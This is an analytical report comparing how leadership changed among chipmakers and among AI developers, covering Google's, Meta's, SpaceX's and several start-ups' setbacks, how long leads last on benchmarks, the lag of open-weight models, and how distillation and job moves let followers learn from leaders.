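A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuits on a wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Nikon and Canon overtook American manufacturers in the 1980s and led the market in the 1990s. The Dutch company ASML, founded in 1984, passed them in the early 2000s with a machine that measured one wafer while printing another. ASML then adopted immersion lithography, which sharpens the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer, faster than Nikon did.

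For years, the industry was stuck using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Moving to extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres, required new light sources and optics, according to Communications of the ACM. In the late 1990s, a group of chipmakers led by Intel paid American national laboratories to develop EUV. US officials allowed ASML to join the programme, but they didn't want to help Japanese competitors, so Nikon and Canon had no part in it. Both Japanese companies worked on EUV at home, and Nikon built test machines, but neither sold an EUV machine for mass production. By then ASML had the largest share of the market, so it could expect to spread the cost over more sales.

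Even ASML wanted help paying for its research. In 2012 it persuaded three customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, to commit €1.38 billion to its research over five years and to buy 23 percent of its shares for €3.85 billion, according to ASML (2012). ASML returned the share money to its other shareholders, so only the €1.38 billion was for research. Intel promised €829 million of this, or 60 percent, for EUV and for larger wafers that the industry later abandoned.

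Intel paid for most of a research programme whose results were open to the whole industry, as ASML stressed in a statement carried by Design & Reuse when TSMC joined. Intel's rivals benefited first. TSMC and Samsung were using EUV in mass production by 2019, about four years before Intel.

ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines, and the newest cost more than $400 million each. In 2023 Canon launched a machine that instead presses patterns onto the wafer like a stamp, but it hasn't displaced EUV. China is trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-backed team had a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

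### Did leaders lose to rivals or to newcomers?

The table lists the main changes of leadership in these businesses. In each case, an existing competitor overtook the leader as the technology changed.

| Business | Change of leader | When | Winner's experience in the business | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | American firms to Japanese firms | Early 1980s | About 10 years | New generations of chip |
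| DRAM | Japanese firms to Samsung | 1992 | 9 years | 8-inch wafers |
| DRAM | Samsung to SK hynix | 2025 | About 40 years | High-bandwidth memory |
| Logic chips | Intel to TSMC | 2018 | 31 years | 7-nanometre generation |
| Lithography | Nikon to ASML | Early 2000s | Nearly 20 years | Faster machines, then immersion |

The link between new technology and changes of leader is weaker evidence of cause than it looks, because chip technology changes every few years and almost any change of leader will come close to a new generation. The leader kept its place through most new generations, as Samsung's long run shows. A new technology gives rivals an opening, but whether they can use it depends on what they can already do. SK hynix could stack memory chips because it already made very good ones, and TSMC had been manufacturing for other companies for three decades when Intel fell behind.

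Samsung was a newcomer to DRAM in 1983 and led the market nine years later, after about three generations of chips. If generations are a better measure of time than years, a new AI developer might do the same much faster, since AI models improve every few months. But nobody has repeated Samsung's rise in DRAM since factories began to cost billions of dollars. The Chinese company CXMT has reached fourth place in ten years. YMTC, another Chinese company that started in 2016, ranked third in shipments of NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, in the second quarter of 2026. It didn't simply copy the leaders, since it made its control circuits and memory cells on separate wafers and joined them together. CXMT and YMTC are the best exceptions to the rule that newcomers stay small, but neither leads its market.

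### Does anyone come back?

When GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing the most advanced chips in 2018, SemiAccurate's *And then there were three* (2018) observed that none of the foundries that had already given up on them seemed to have started again. GlobalFoundries hasn't either. It receives American public money, but for specialised chips made with older processes. Taiwan's UMC is moving up to a 12-nanometre process through a partnership with Intel, but that is still several generations behind.

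In these cases, no firm that fell behind has returned to the front, even with public money, which is usually said to be necessary. Rapidus and CXMT are new companies rather than returning ones, although both draw on knowledge from older firms. Returning is harder than staying because a firm that has skipped two or three generations must learn in one step what its rivals learned gradually, and each step now costs more.

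Public money has done more for companies that were still competing. Without its rescue, Hynix would probably not have survived to overtake Samsung more than 20 years later. But such help often fails. Qimonda and Elpida went bankrupt despite government support, and Intel's recovery is still uncertain. Hynix was also lucky that customers began to want a product it was especially good at making.

### Shared suppliers and second sources

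Chipmakers buy most of their equipment from the same suppliers, so a trailing firm can buy some of the leader's technology. This helped Samsung in the 1980s and CXMT more recently, until American and Dutch export controls kept the best machines out of China. Firms can also buy processes from each other. GlobalFoundries licensed its 14-nanometre process from Samsung, and Taiwanese DRAM makers got theirs from partners about six months after development, according to Cadence.

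Shared technology kept these firms in the race longer but did not make them profitable. GlobalFoundries had already installed at least one EUV machine when it dropped out. It could buy the same equipment as TSMC but couldn't spread the cost over as many chips. The Taiwanese DRAM makers were always behind their partners, and the survivors now make mostly older products.

Customers want a second source, another supplier they can turn to if the first fails or raises its prices. In the early 1980s, IBM insisted on a second maker of Intel's processors, which helped AMD become Intel's main rival. But because every customer benefits from a second source and the first to place a large order takes most of the risk, each has a reason to let another go first.

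The risk is greatest in logic chips, because designers adapt each chip to one foundry's process and must redo much of the work to move it. A possible Rapidus customer worried that it couldn't return to TSMC if it left and Rapidus failed, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026). Although customers wanted an alternative to TSMC, Intel had no announced 18A customer before TSMC began to run short of capacity. By late 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were struggling to get enough TSMC capacity for their processors, according to an analyst quoted in Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. Governments have paid much of the cost of developing alternative suppliers, which customers wanted but wouldn't fund themselves.

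Ordinary DRAM is easier to buy from several companies because different manufacturers' chips follow the same standards. Standardisation lets a trailing firm find customers quickly, but it also lets those customers leave over a small difference in price. This is one reason three large DRAM makers have survived, and also why Qimonda and Elpida could always find buyers but not at prices high enough to stay in business.

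## Which AI developers have fallen back, and what did they do next?

Some AI developers have recovered from serious setbacks within about two years, whereas no chipmaker that gave up the most advanced processes has returned to the front. Google recovered after a weak start in 2023, and Meta after its Llama 4 models failed in 2025. Elon Musk's SpaceX is still trying to catch up, and earns billions of dollars by renting chips to its rivals. Several start-ups stopped training large models, and Apple decided to license one from Google.

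### Google's slow start

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no chatbot on general release, though it was not behind in technical knowledge. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and it had used its own AI chips since 2015. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, showed the chatbot making a mistake about a space telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

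That April, Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. In December 2023 it announced Gemini, whose best model was roughly level with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier. In 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to make pictures of people because many of the pictures were historically absurd. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the leaderboard where users compare two answers in March 2025, about two years after the Bard advertisement. In October 2026, Google also led the index of professional tasks in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, where Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.1 percent.

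Google had little reason to be discouraged. Alphabet made a profit of $74 billion in 2023, mostly from advertising, and chatbots threatened the search engine that earned much of it. Spending on Gemini both protected that income and opened a new market, so Google had more to gain from a good model than a start-up did, as Vickers would have predicted. Its recovery shows that a rich company can turn good research into good products late, but it is weaker evidence that a developer whose research is behind can catch up.

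### Meta pays to start again

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with test results that seemed to beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, but users and independent testers found the models mediocre. According to *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026), Meta had tuned special versions for prominent benchmarks and then released different ones. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results a little. Meta never released the largest Llama 4 model and brought out no new language model for a year.

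Meta responded by spending more. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. It offered one researcher $250 million. By August it had recruited more than 50 researchers, several of them from OpenAI. In October it laid off 600 people from its older AI units.

Even with this team, Meta was still behind in March 2026, when it postponed its first new model because the model did worse than Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Meta released the model as Muse Spark on April 8, a year and three days after Llama 4.

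Meta then improved quickly. In September its fourth Muse Spark model in five months, which only Meta's partners could use, came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Muse Wonder and a more capable version, Muse Wonder Full, followed on October 12. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. The standard Muse Wonder scored 52.

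Meta sold most developers the standard version because it offered Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers to its coding tool, as Fried reported. In November the standard version scored 44 on a revised index and cost $6.95 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). That week PYMNTS reported a score of 65 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2. If both scores come from the same version of the index, Meta's standard version was 21 points behind.

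Williams suspected in April that the benchmark scores of Meta's Muse Spark overstated how useful it was, because Anthropic and OpenAI were better at the later stages of training that give a model its judgement and personality. He expected Meta's devotion to metrics to help it catch up but to be a poor guide once it was close to the leaders.

Poor execution explains Meta's fall better than discouragement does. Meta behaved like the players in Klein and Schmutzler's experiment who fell behind and then made the maximum effort. It could afford to do so because it made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, controls a majority of shareholder votes. He also has a reason to avoid depending on another company's model. In a 2024 essay on open-source AI, he described how Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones.

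Zuckerberg has still prepared for Meta to have more computing capacity than it needs, telling shareholders in May 2026 that the company could sell any surplus as a cloud service, according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. By July, Meta was in talks to lease computing capacity to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years, according to reports cited by Fortune (2026). The deal would bring in at most $5 billion a year, about 4 percent of the $125 billion to $145 billion that Meta planned to invest in 2026, which is too little to suggest a retreat.

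### SpaceX becomes its rivals' landlord

Unlike most trailing developers, Musk's start-up xAI, which makes the Grok models, had more chips than it could use. In 2024 it opened the first part of Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, after 122 days of work. But during 2025 it used less than half of Colossus's computing capacity, according to a New York Times report summarised in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*.

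Grok had few paying customers. In a survey of more than 260,000 American AI users in the second quarter of 2026, 0.174 percent said they paid for Grok, nearly unchanged from a year earlier, while more than 6 percent paid for ChatGPT. In March, 7 percent of about 500 respondents to another survey said their company used Grok and planned to continue, compared with 48 percent for Claude. Both surveys appear in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

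SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 for $250 billion in stock. According to SpaceX's prospectus, published that May, its AI segment, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. That was more than the $4.4 billion SpaceX earned from Starlink, its satellite-internet business. The company's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion in the first three months of 2026. In March, Musk said he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up". By late May, more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the merger, including some from the teams that built the infrastructure for new models, according to The Standard.

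In May, SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, the older part of the site, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Grok would continue to run on Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The agreements also cover some of Colossus 2. After a cheaper introductory period, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. According to the prospectus, SpaceX could then use the capacity for its own projects, and was already training Grok 5 on Colossus 2.

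Many people took the lease as a sign of surrender. Musk wrote on X that month, "I will never give up. Never." He said SpaceX might need the chips back, and asked critics to judge xAI in three years.

More leases followed. According to The Next Web, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips, which it described as bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini. Reflection AI, a start-up founded by two former DeepMind researchers, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July (Curry, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*). Anthropic also leased more capacity, which will raise its rent to about $3.1 billion a month.

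### Did renting out the chips hold Grok back?

Grok improved sharply in the months after the first lease. In August, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points higher than Grok 4.3. That put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

The recovery didn't last. By early October, Grok 4.7 was sixth on Vals AI's index, behind a model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi and 14 points behind Google's. On November 10, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Musk said the next version, Grok 4.8, would be "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

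Staff losses and repeated rebuilding are more likely causes of Grok's weakness than a shortage of chips, since xAI was already behind when more than half of Colossus stood idle. For Grok 4.8, xAI replaced the software it used for reinforcement learning and for running its models.

In late November, the New York Times reported that Musk had temporarily renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August, the month Grok 4.6 reached the front. He also threatened to fire anyone who wasted chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'*, reads the name as a warning that renting out compute could pay better than developing AI. According to IBTimes UK, Musk told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores, while a Morningstar analyst made the direct comparison, saying that renting out compute brought in far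 more money than Grok. The name sounds like discouragement, but Musk may have meant it to shame his engineers into working harder.

The figures support the analyst. Google's rent comes to about $11.50 an hour for each chip, including the supporting equipment, which is roughly four to eight times what Denain and Wu assumed for an older chip. If SpaceX kept as many chips for Grok as Google is renting, it would give up about $11 billion a year, more than three times what Grok and X together earned in 2025. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, calculated that the original Anthropic and Google rents would repay the roughly $40 billion cost of the data centres in about 18 months, before depreciation and running costs. (A REIT is a company that owns property and lets it out.)

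Alderson thinks the leases had several causes. Chips were scarce, SpaceX builds data centres unusually fast, and the company wanted to look profitable before it sold shares to the public in June. He also notes that Musk was suing OpenAI and may have wanted to help its main competitor. A company short of cash has reason to rent out unused chips whether or not it is discouraged.

It may explain more of what SpaceX has done since, because renting has become a business in its own right and is no longer just a use for spare chips. The AI segment's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Most of it was rent. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the third quarter, according to Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates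 as AI business surges*. Once the three tenants are paying in full, their rent will come to about $50 billion a year, roughly three quarters of what SpaceX would spend on AI equipment and buildings in a year at that pace.

SpaceX has also narrowed its AI work. It ended its AI companions project in September and moved engineers from another project to Grok's core abilities. In November it disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok's image and video generator, though it didn't withdraw the product. These cuts could be the start of a retreat or an attempt to concentrate on the main model.

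The purchase of Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, suggests that SpaceX hasn't given up. In April it obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares, and it later exercised the option. Peers, in *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI*, took the deal as a sign that xAI couldn't catch up in coding by itself. That may be right, but a company planning to leave the race would be unlikely to pay four times what Meta had invested in Scale AI to catch up. Musk told Cursor's staff that Grok badly needed to catch up, and that SpaceX had to build very powerful AI before others did, according to an account in The Information cited by Gizmodo. SpaceX had not left the race by December 2026, and Grok 5 was still in development.

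The leases helped Anthropic, the company SpaceX most needed to catch. Anthropic had been rationing its customers' use of Claude and eased the limits after leasing Colossus 1. SpaceX can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, but that wouldn't undo the gains in customers and revenue that Anthropic made in the meantime.

### Start-ups that sold their teams

In 2024 three American start-ups gave up training large general models after larger companies hired their leaders. In each deal, the larger company also paid to license the start-up's technology, so the start-up survived. The table shows the payments that news organisations reported at the time.

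| Start-up | Hiring company | Date | Payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft | March 2024 | About $650 million | Two of the three founders and most of the 70 staff |
| Adept | Amazon | June 2024 | About $330 million | The chief executive, other founders and part of the staff |
| Character.AI | Google | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of the 130 staff |

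Inflection wasn't far behind when its team left. Less than two weeks earlier, it had released a model that came close to GPT-4 on Inflection's own tests, using about 40 percent as much computing for training. It had raised $1.3 billion the previous summer, but its assistant, Pi, brought in little revenue, so the company would have had to ask investors to pay for the next model too.

The other two were open about the cost. Adept said continuing would have meant spending much of its time raising money for models instead of building its product, software that operates other programs. Dominic Perella, Character.AI's interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very large start-up. The company kept its chatbot service, which had some 20 million monthly users, and began to rely more on other developers' models.

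A start-up that can't raise enough money has to stop even if its managers want to continue. In practice, stopping for lack of money is hard to distinguish from discouragement, because investors won't fund a start-up when they think its chances are poor.

The deals also reduced the financial loss from leaving the race. A start-up that rented its computing had no chips to rent out, but large companies would pay for its researchers. The licence fees returned money to investors who might otherwise have lost most of it. As with the disk-drive mergers, the expertise stayed in the industry. Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, became a technical leader of Gemini, so the exit of one trailing developer helped another to recover.

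### The Chinese start-ups that stopped and the ones that didn't

01.AI, founded in 2023 by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, withdrew in a similar way. In October 2024 its Yi-Lightning model ranked sixth on the leaderboard where users compare models' answers. In January 2025 Lee said the company would stop training the largest models, which he thought only big technology companies could afford. Much of the team that trained them moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. 01.AI then sold business software, some of it built on DeepSeek's open-weight models. Another start-up, Baichuan, turned to medical AI.

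Starting in October 2022, American export controls cut Chinese companies off from the best chips, which raised the cost of every training run. But Moonshot faced the same controls and kept developing models. After DeepSeek's R1 model overshadowed its Kimi chatbot in January 2025, Moonshot reportedly cut its advertising and concentrated on research. By December 2026, it had the best open-weight model in the world.

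Moonshot had raised more than $1 billion in early 2024 in a round led by Alibaba, partly in credits for Alibaba's cloud. It may therefore have had easier access to chips as well as more money, and its history doesn't show which mattered more. Still, Moonshot is an example of a start-up that fell behind and recovered without a profitable older business.

DeepSeek's success affected its rivals in different ways. Its free model was good enough for 01.AI to build products on, which made it harder for 01.AI to justify training its own. For Moonshot, DeepSeek's success was also proof that a Chinese laboratory with limited chips could come close to the leading developers.

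### Apple rents a model

Apple could have paid to compete, since it made a profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year. Instead, in January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's own models would be based on Google's Gemini, including those behind a new version of Siri. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. That is roughly a twelfth of what Anthropic was spending on computing for training, research and internal use.

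Apple trained smaller models of its own but was never a frontier developer, so it didn't exit in the strict sense. It announced a much more capable Siri in 2024, then postponed it in March 2025 because it didn't work reliably. That summer, Meta hired Ruoming Pang, the head of the team that built Apple's models, with a package reportedly worth more than $200 million.

Apple fell behind because of poor execution, but it had less reason than Google or Meta to spend heavily on catching up. It earns most of its money from devices, and few people choose a phone based on which company trained its assistant. It can also switch AI suppliers. Apple resembles General Electric in 1970, which had the money to stay in the computer business but thought it had better uses for that money.

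### What separates those who stayed from those who left

How far a developer had fallen behind doesn't explain whether it stayed in the race. Inflection was close to the best model when its team left, and 01.AI ranked among the leading developers a few months before it withdrew. Meta was much further behind after Llama 4 but stayed. The gap mattered more in the laboratory experiments, but players there didn't have to raise money for their next move.

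The companies differ more clearly in whether they had money from another business. Google and Meta could spend for years without asking anyone for more money, while Inflection, Adept and Character.AI couldn't. SpaceX is in between, because Starlink's profits didn't cover its AI losses and it also needed rental income and money from new shareholders. Moonshot and Apple don't fit this pattern.

A company that can use a model in its own products has a reason to want a good one, but not necessarily to train it. Apple has Siri, and Character.AI had millions of users, yet both turned to other developers' models. Meta seems to have been motivated more by fear of depending on a competitor than by its need for a chatbot.

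Renting out chips has so far kept developers in the race as much as it has drawn them out. In the war-of-attrition calculation, rent makes a firm leave sooner, but SpaceX keeps adding capacity, so it can collect rent and still train Grok. Google leads or nearly leads the race while supplying computing to Anthropic. A lease to a rival is therefore weak evidence by itself that a developer is leaving. It would be stronger evidence if SpaceX stopped keeping enough chips for new versions of Grok.

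Staff losses are also hard to interpret, because researchers leave a laboratory they expect to fail, and their departure makes failure more likely. Meta replaced its team at enormous expense, which a start-up could not have afforded. SpaceX lost more than 50 people and still briefly reached the front in August, so a developer can survive losses on that scale.

Founders control all three large companies that kept competing. Musk controls SpaceX, Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Apple has no controlling shareholder. A controlling founder can keep paying for a project that other shareholders would abandon, either from better judgement or because he hates to lose. But founders also led Inflection, Character.AI and 01.AI, which left the race when the next model became too expensive. Google, Meta and SpaceX all have large older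 businesses as well as controlling founders, so these cases can't show which of the two kept them in the race.

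## How long does a lead among AI developers last?

Most measurements suggest that leads among AI developers are short, though several understate the gaps between developers. A short lead should discourage rivals less than a lasting one. Google and Meta each took a year or more to recover from a bad model, but first place changed hands much faster.

### First place lasts weeks or months

Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into a single index of capability. The table shows successive high scores on it.

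| Release date | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

On these scores, Google led for about three weeks, then OpenAI for ten, then Google again for two. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and missed first place by 0.6 points.

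The margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's range is 154.4 to 164.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 155.1 to 165.4 for GPT-5.4 Pro, so first place may not have changed in March. The leader can also depend on how much computing the models use to answer. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its highest setting in late November 2026, but the leading models tied at 62 one setting lower.

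Developers also stay on the OECD's frontier of price and quality for only a few months. Each month the OECD finds the cheapest model at each level of quality, and a developer is on the frontier if no rival offers a better model for the same price or less. A $10 model that scores 60 and a $1 model that scores 50 can both be on the frontier, but a $2 model that scores 45 can't, because the $1 model is better and cheaper. Since a cheap model of modest quality can qualify, the growth from two developers on the frontier to eight doesn't mean that all eight were competing to have the best model.

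The OECD also cites *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, as evidence that turnover affects both large technology companies and specialised AI laboratories. Some customers can easily follow these changes. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, switching can be as simple as changing a model's name in a line of code.

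### How much of a gap survives a new release

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies 422 models on LM Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two models. LM Arena rates models much as chess federations rate players. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of their comparisons, and a 200-point lead raises that to 76 percent.

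Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, the gap to the 20th by 61 percent, and the gap to the 50th by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, so the gaps didn't shrink only because a few companies released more models.

Some of the narrowing may come from how the leaderboard works. With more developers competing, the tenth-best model will tend to be closer to the best one even if the typical model is no closer. Users comparing two answers also can't reward the better model when both answers are good enough.

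Suppose 30 percent of questions are hard enough to separate two models. The better model wins all of those, and users choose at random on the rest, so it wins 65 percent of comparisons and leads by about 108 points. If both models improve until only 10 percent of questions separate them, the better one wins 55 percent and its lead falls to 35 points. That fall of two thirds is about as large as the one for the 50th-ranked model, even though the better model still wins every hard question. Raman and colleagues include a category of hard questions in their averages, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

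They also measured how much a developer catches up when it replaces its best model. For 106 replacements by 12 developers, they compared the old model's gap to its best rival with the new model's improvement, in each of eight categories such as coding and mathematics. For every ten points further behind the old model was, the new one gained 4.8 points more. About half of an unusually large gap therefore remains after one release, and about a quarter after two.

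Luck could produce a pattern like this through regression to the mean. If a model's rating is too low by chance, its developer will look further behind than it is, and will seem to improve more when its next model gets a fair rating. To measure this effect, Raman and colleagues randomly split 116,257 user comparisons into halves and rated the same models on each half. Models that looked further behind in one half seemed to improve in the other, with a coefficient of 0.10, even though the models hadn't changed. These comparisons covered only four months and three of the eight categories, but they suggest that luck is much too weak to produce a coefficient of 0.48.

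However, trailing developers may never draw level. The calculation uses a separate usual rate of improvement for each developer in each category, so the coefficient measures how fast a developer returns to its usual distance from the leader. For example, if the leader gains 20 points between releases and a follower gains 10 points plus 0.48 times the gap, the follower will settle about 21 points behind.

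When Raman and colleagues compared subjects within the same release, the coefficient rose to 0.95, so developers fix their weak subjects almost completely in one release. This suggests that a developer behind in every subject takes longer to catch up than the coefficient of 0.48 implies.

The data also allow a rough test of whether strong rivals discourage developers. If they do, a developer should follow a model of a given strength with a weaker successor when its best rival is stronger. Successors were an estimated 0.8 points weaker for every ten points of rival strength, but this could easily be due to chance. Each of the 12 developers had also replaced its best model at least four times, so the sample excludes any that gave up early.

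### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. A lag measured on release day leaves out the wait for the next open-weight model. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on December 3, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days.

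Epoch AI's estimate of four months includes such waits, because it is an average over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Epoch AI also counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, but the uncertainty is large enough that Kimi K2.6 may have been as good as some models released after Gemini 3 Pro.

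The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively for public tests.

Estimates for particular skills also tend to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated a lag of four months on narrow cybersecurity tasks and seven on longer ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

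It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it falling from nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, to between two and three and a half months for recent models. AISI also found a narrower gap than in most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Older comparisons are especially sensitive to the choice of test. The ten-month figure is based on matching DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that argues each period needs its own tests, matches DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

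The gap in capability can also grow even when the lag in months does not. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind and probably six. That was a shorter lag than before, but he called the months "denser" because much more now happens in each one.

Models small enough for customers to run on their own machines are further behind. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the overall lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. But the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

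### How trailing developers learn from leaders

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of tasks and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gets worked examples without paying experts to write them or repeating the research behind the stronger model. This can bring a follower close to the leader, but it is less useful for getting ahead, because the follower is learning from work the leader has already done.

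On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in November. An unnamed American official cited by Reuters said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

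Assessments of Kimi K3 support the view that distillation is only one factor. Mowshowitz thought Moonshot had clearly distilled Claude, but that this fell far short of explaining the model's quality. He attributed many of its gains to its size. The policy analyst Dean Ball also thought distillation alone couldn't explain the model's results, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. The newsletter Interconnects credited Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and the model's design. None of these writers could see Moonshot's training data, so they were judging from the finished model.

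Mowshowitz also thought that Kimi K3 was further behind in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, than in the later stages of training. This would be expected if distillation had helped Moonshot catch up, because distillation helps most in the later stages.

Followers also learn from what leaders sell and publish. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without fully explaining its training method. The product still showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched it with R1 in 130 days on Raschka's measure. DeepSeek then published R1's weights and training method, which helped other developers.

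Leaders can learn from followers in the same way. Before releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot published experiments in which a new model design matched a standard one while using 20 percent less computing for training. Any American developer could try that design.

Rivals can benefit even from a developer's published measurements. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

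Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. When Meta hired researchers from OpenAI in 2025, it gained some of what they had learned there, even if they brought no documents.

Latecomers can also train a model of a given quality more cheaply. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that training cost $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $340 million for GPT-4.5. On Du's figures, DeepSeek paid nearly twice as much for each operation but needed less than a hundredth as many. Du attributes the smaller number of operations to a design that uses only a small part of the model for each piece of text. The comparison exaggerates the saving because GPT-4.5 was a far more ambitious model. It also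 leaves out the experiments that make up most of a developer's computing costs.

As the computing needed to reach a given quality falls, a developer far behind the leader saves more than one close behind. If the amount needed fell by two thirds a year, a developer arriving a year late would need a third as much computing as the leader used, and one arriving four months late would need 69 percent as much. The decline therefore does more to help new developers enter the market than to help those just behind the leader.

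### Do customers spread their money as well?

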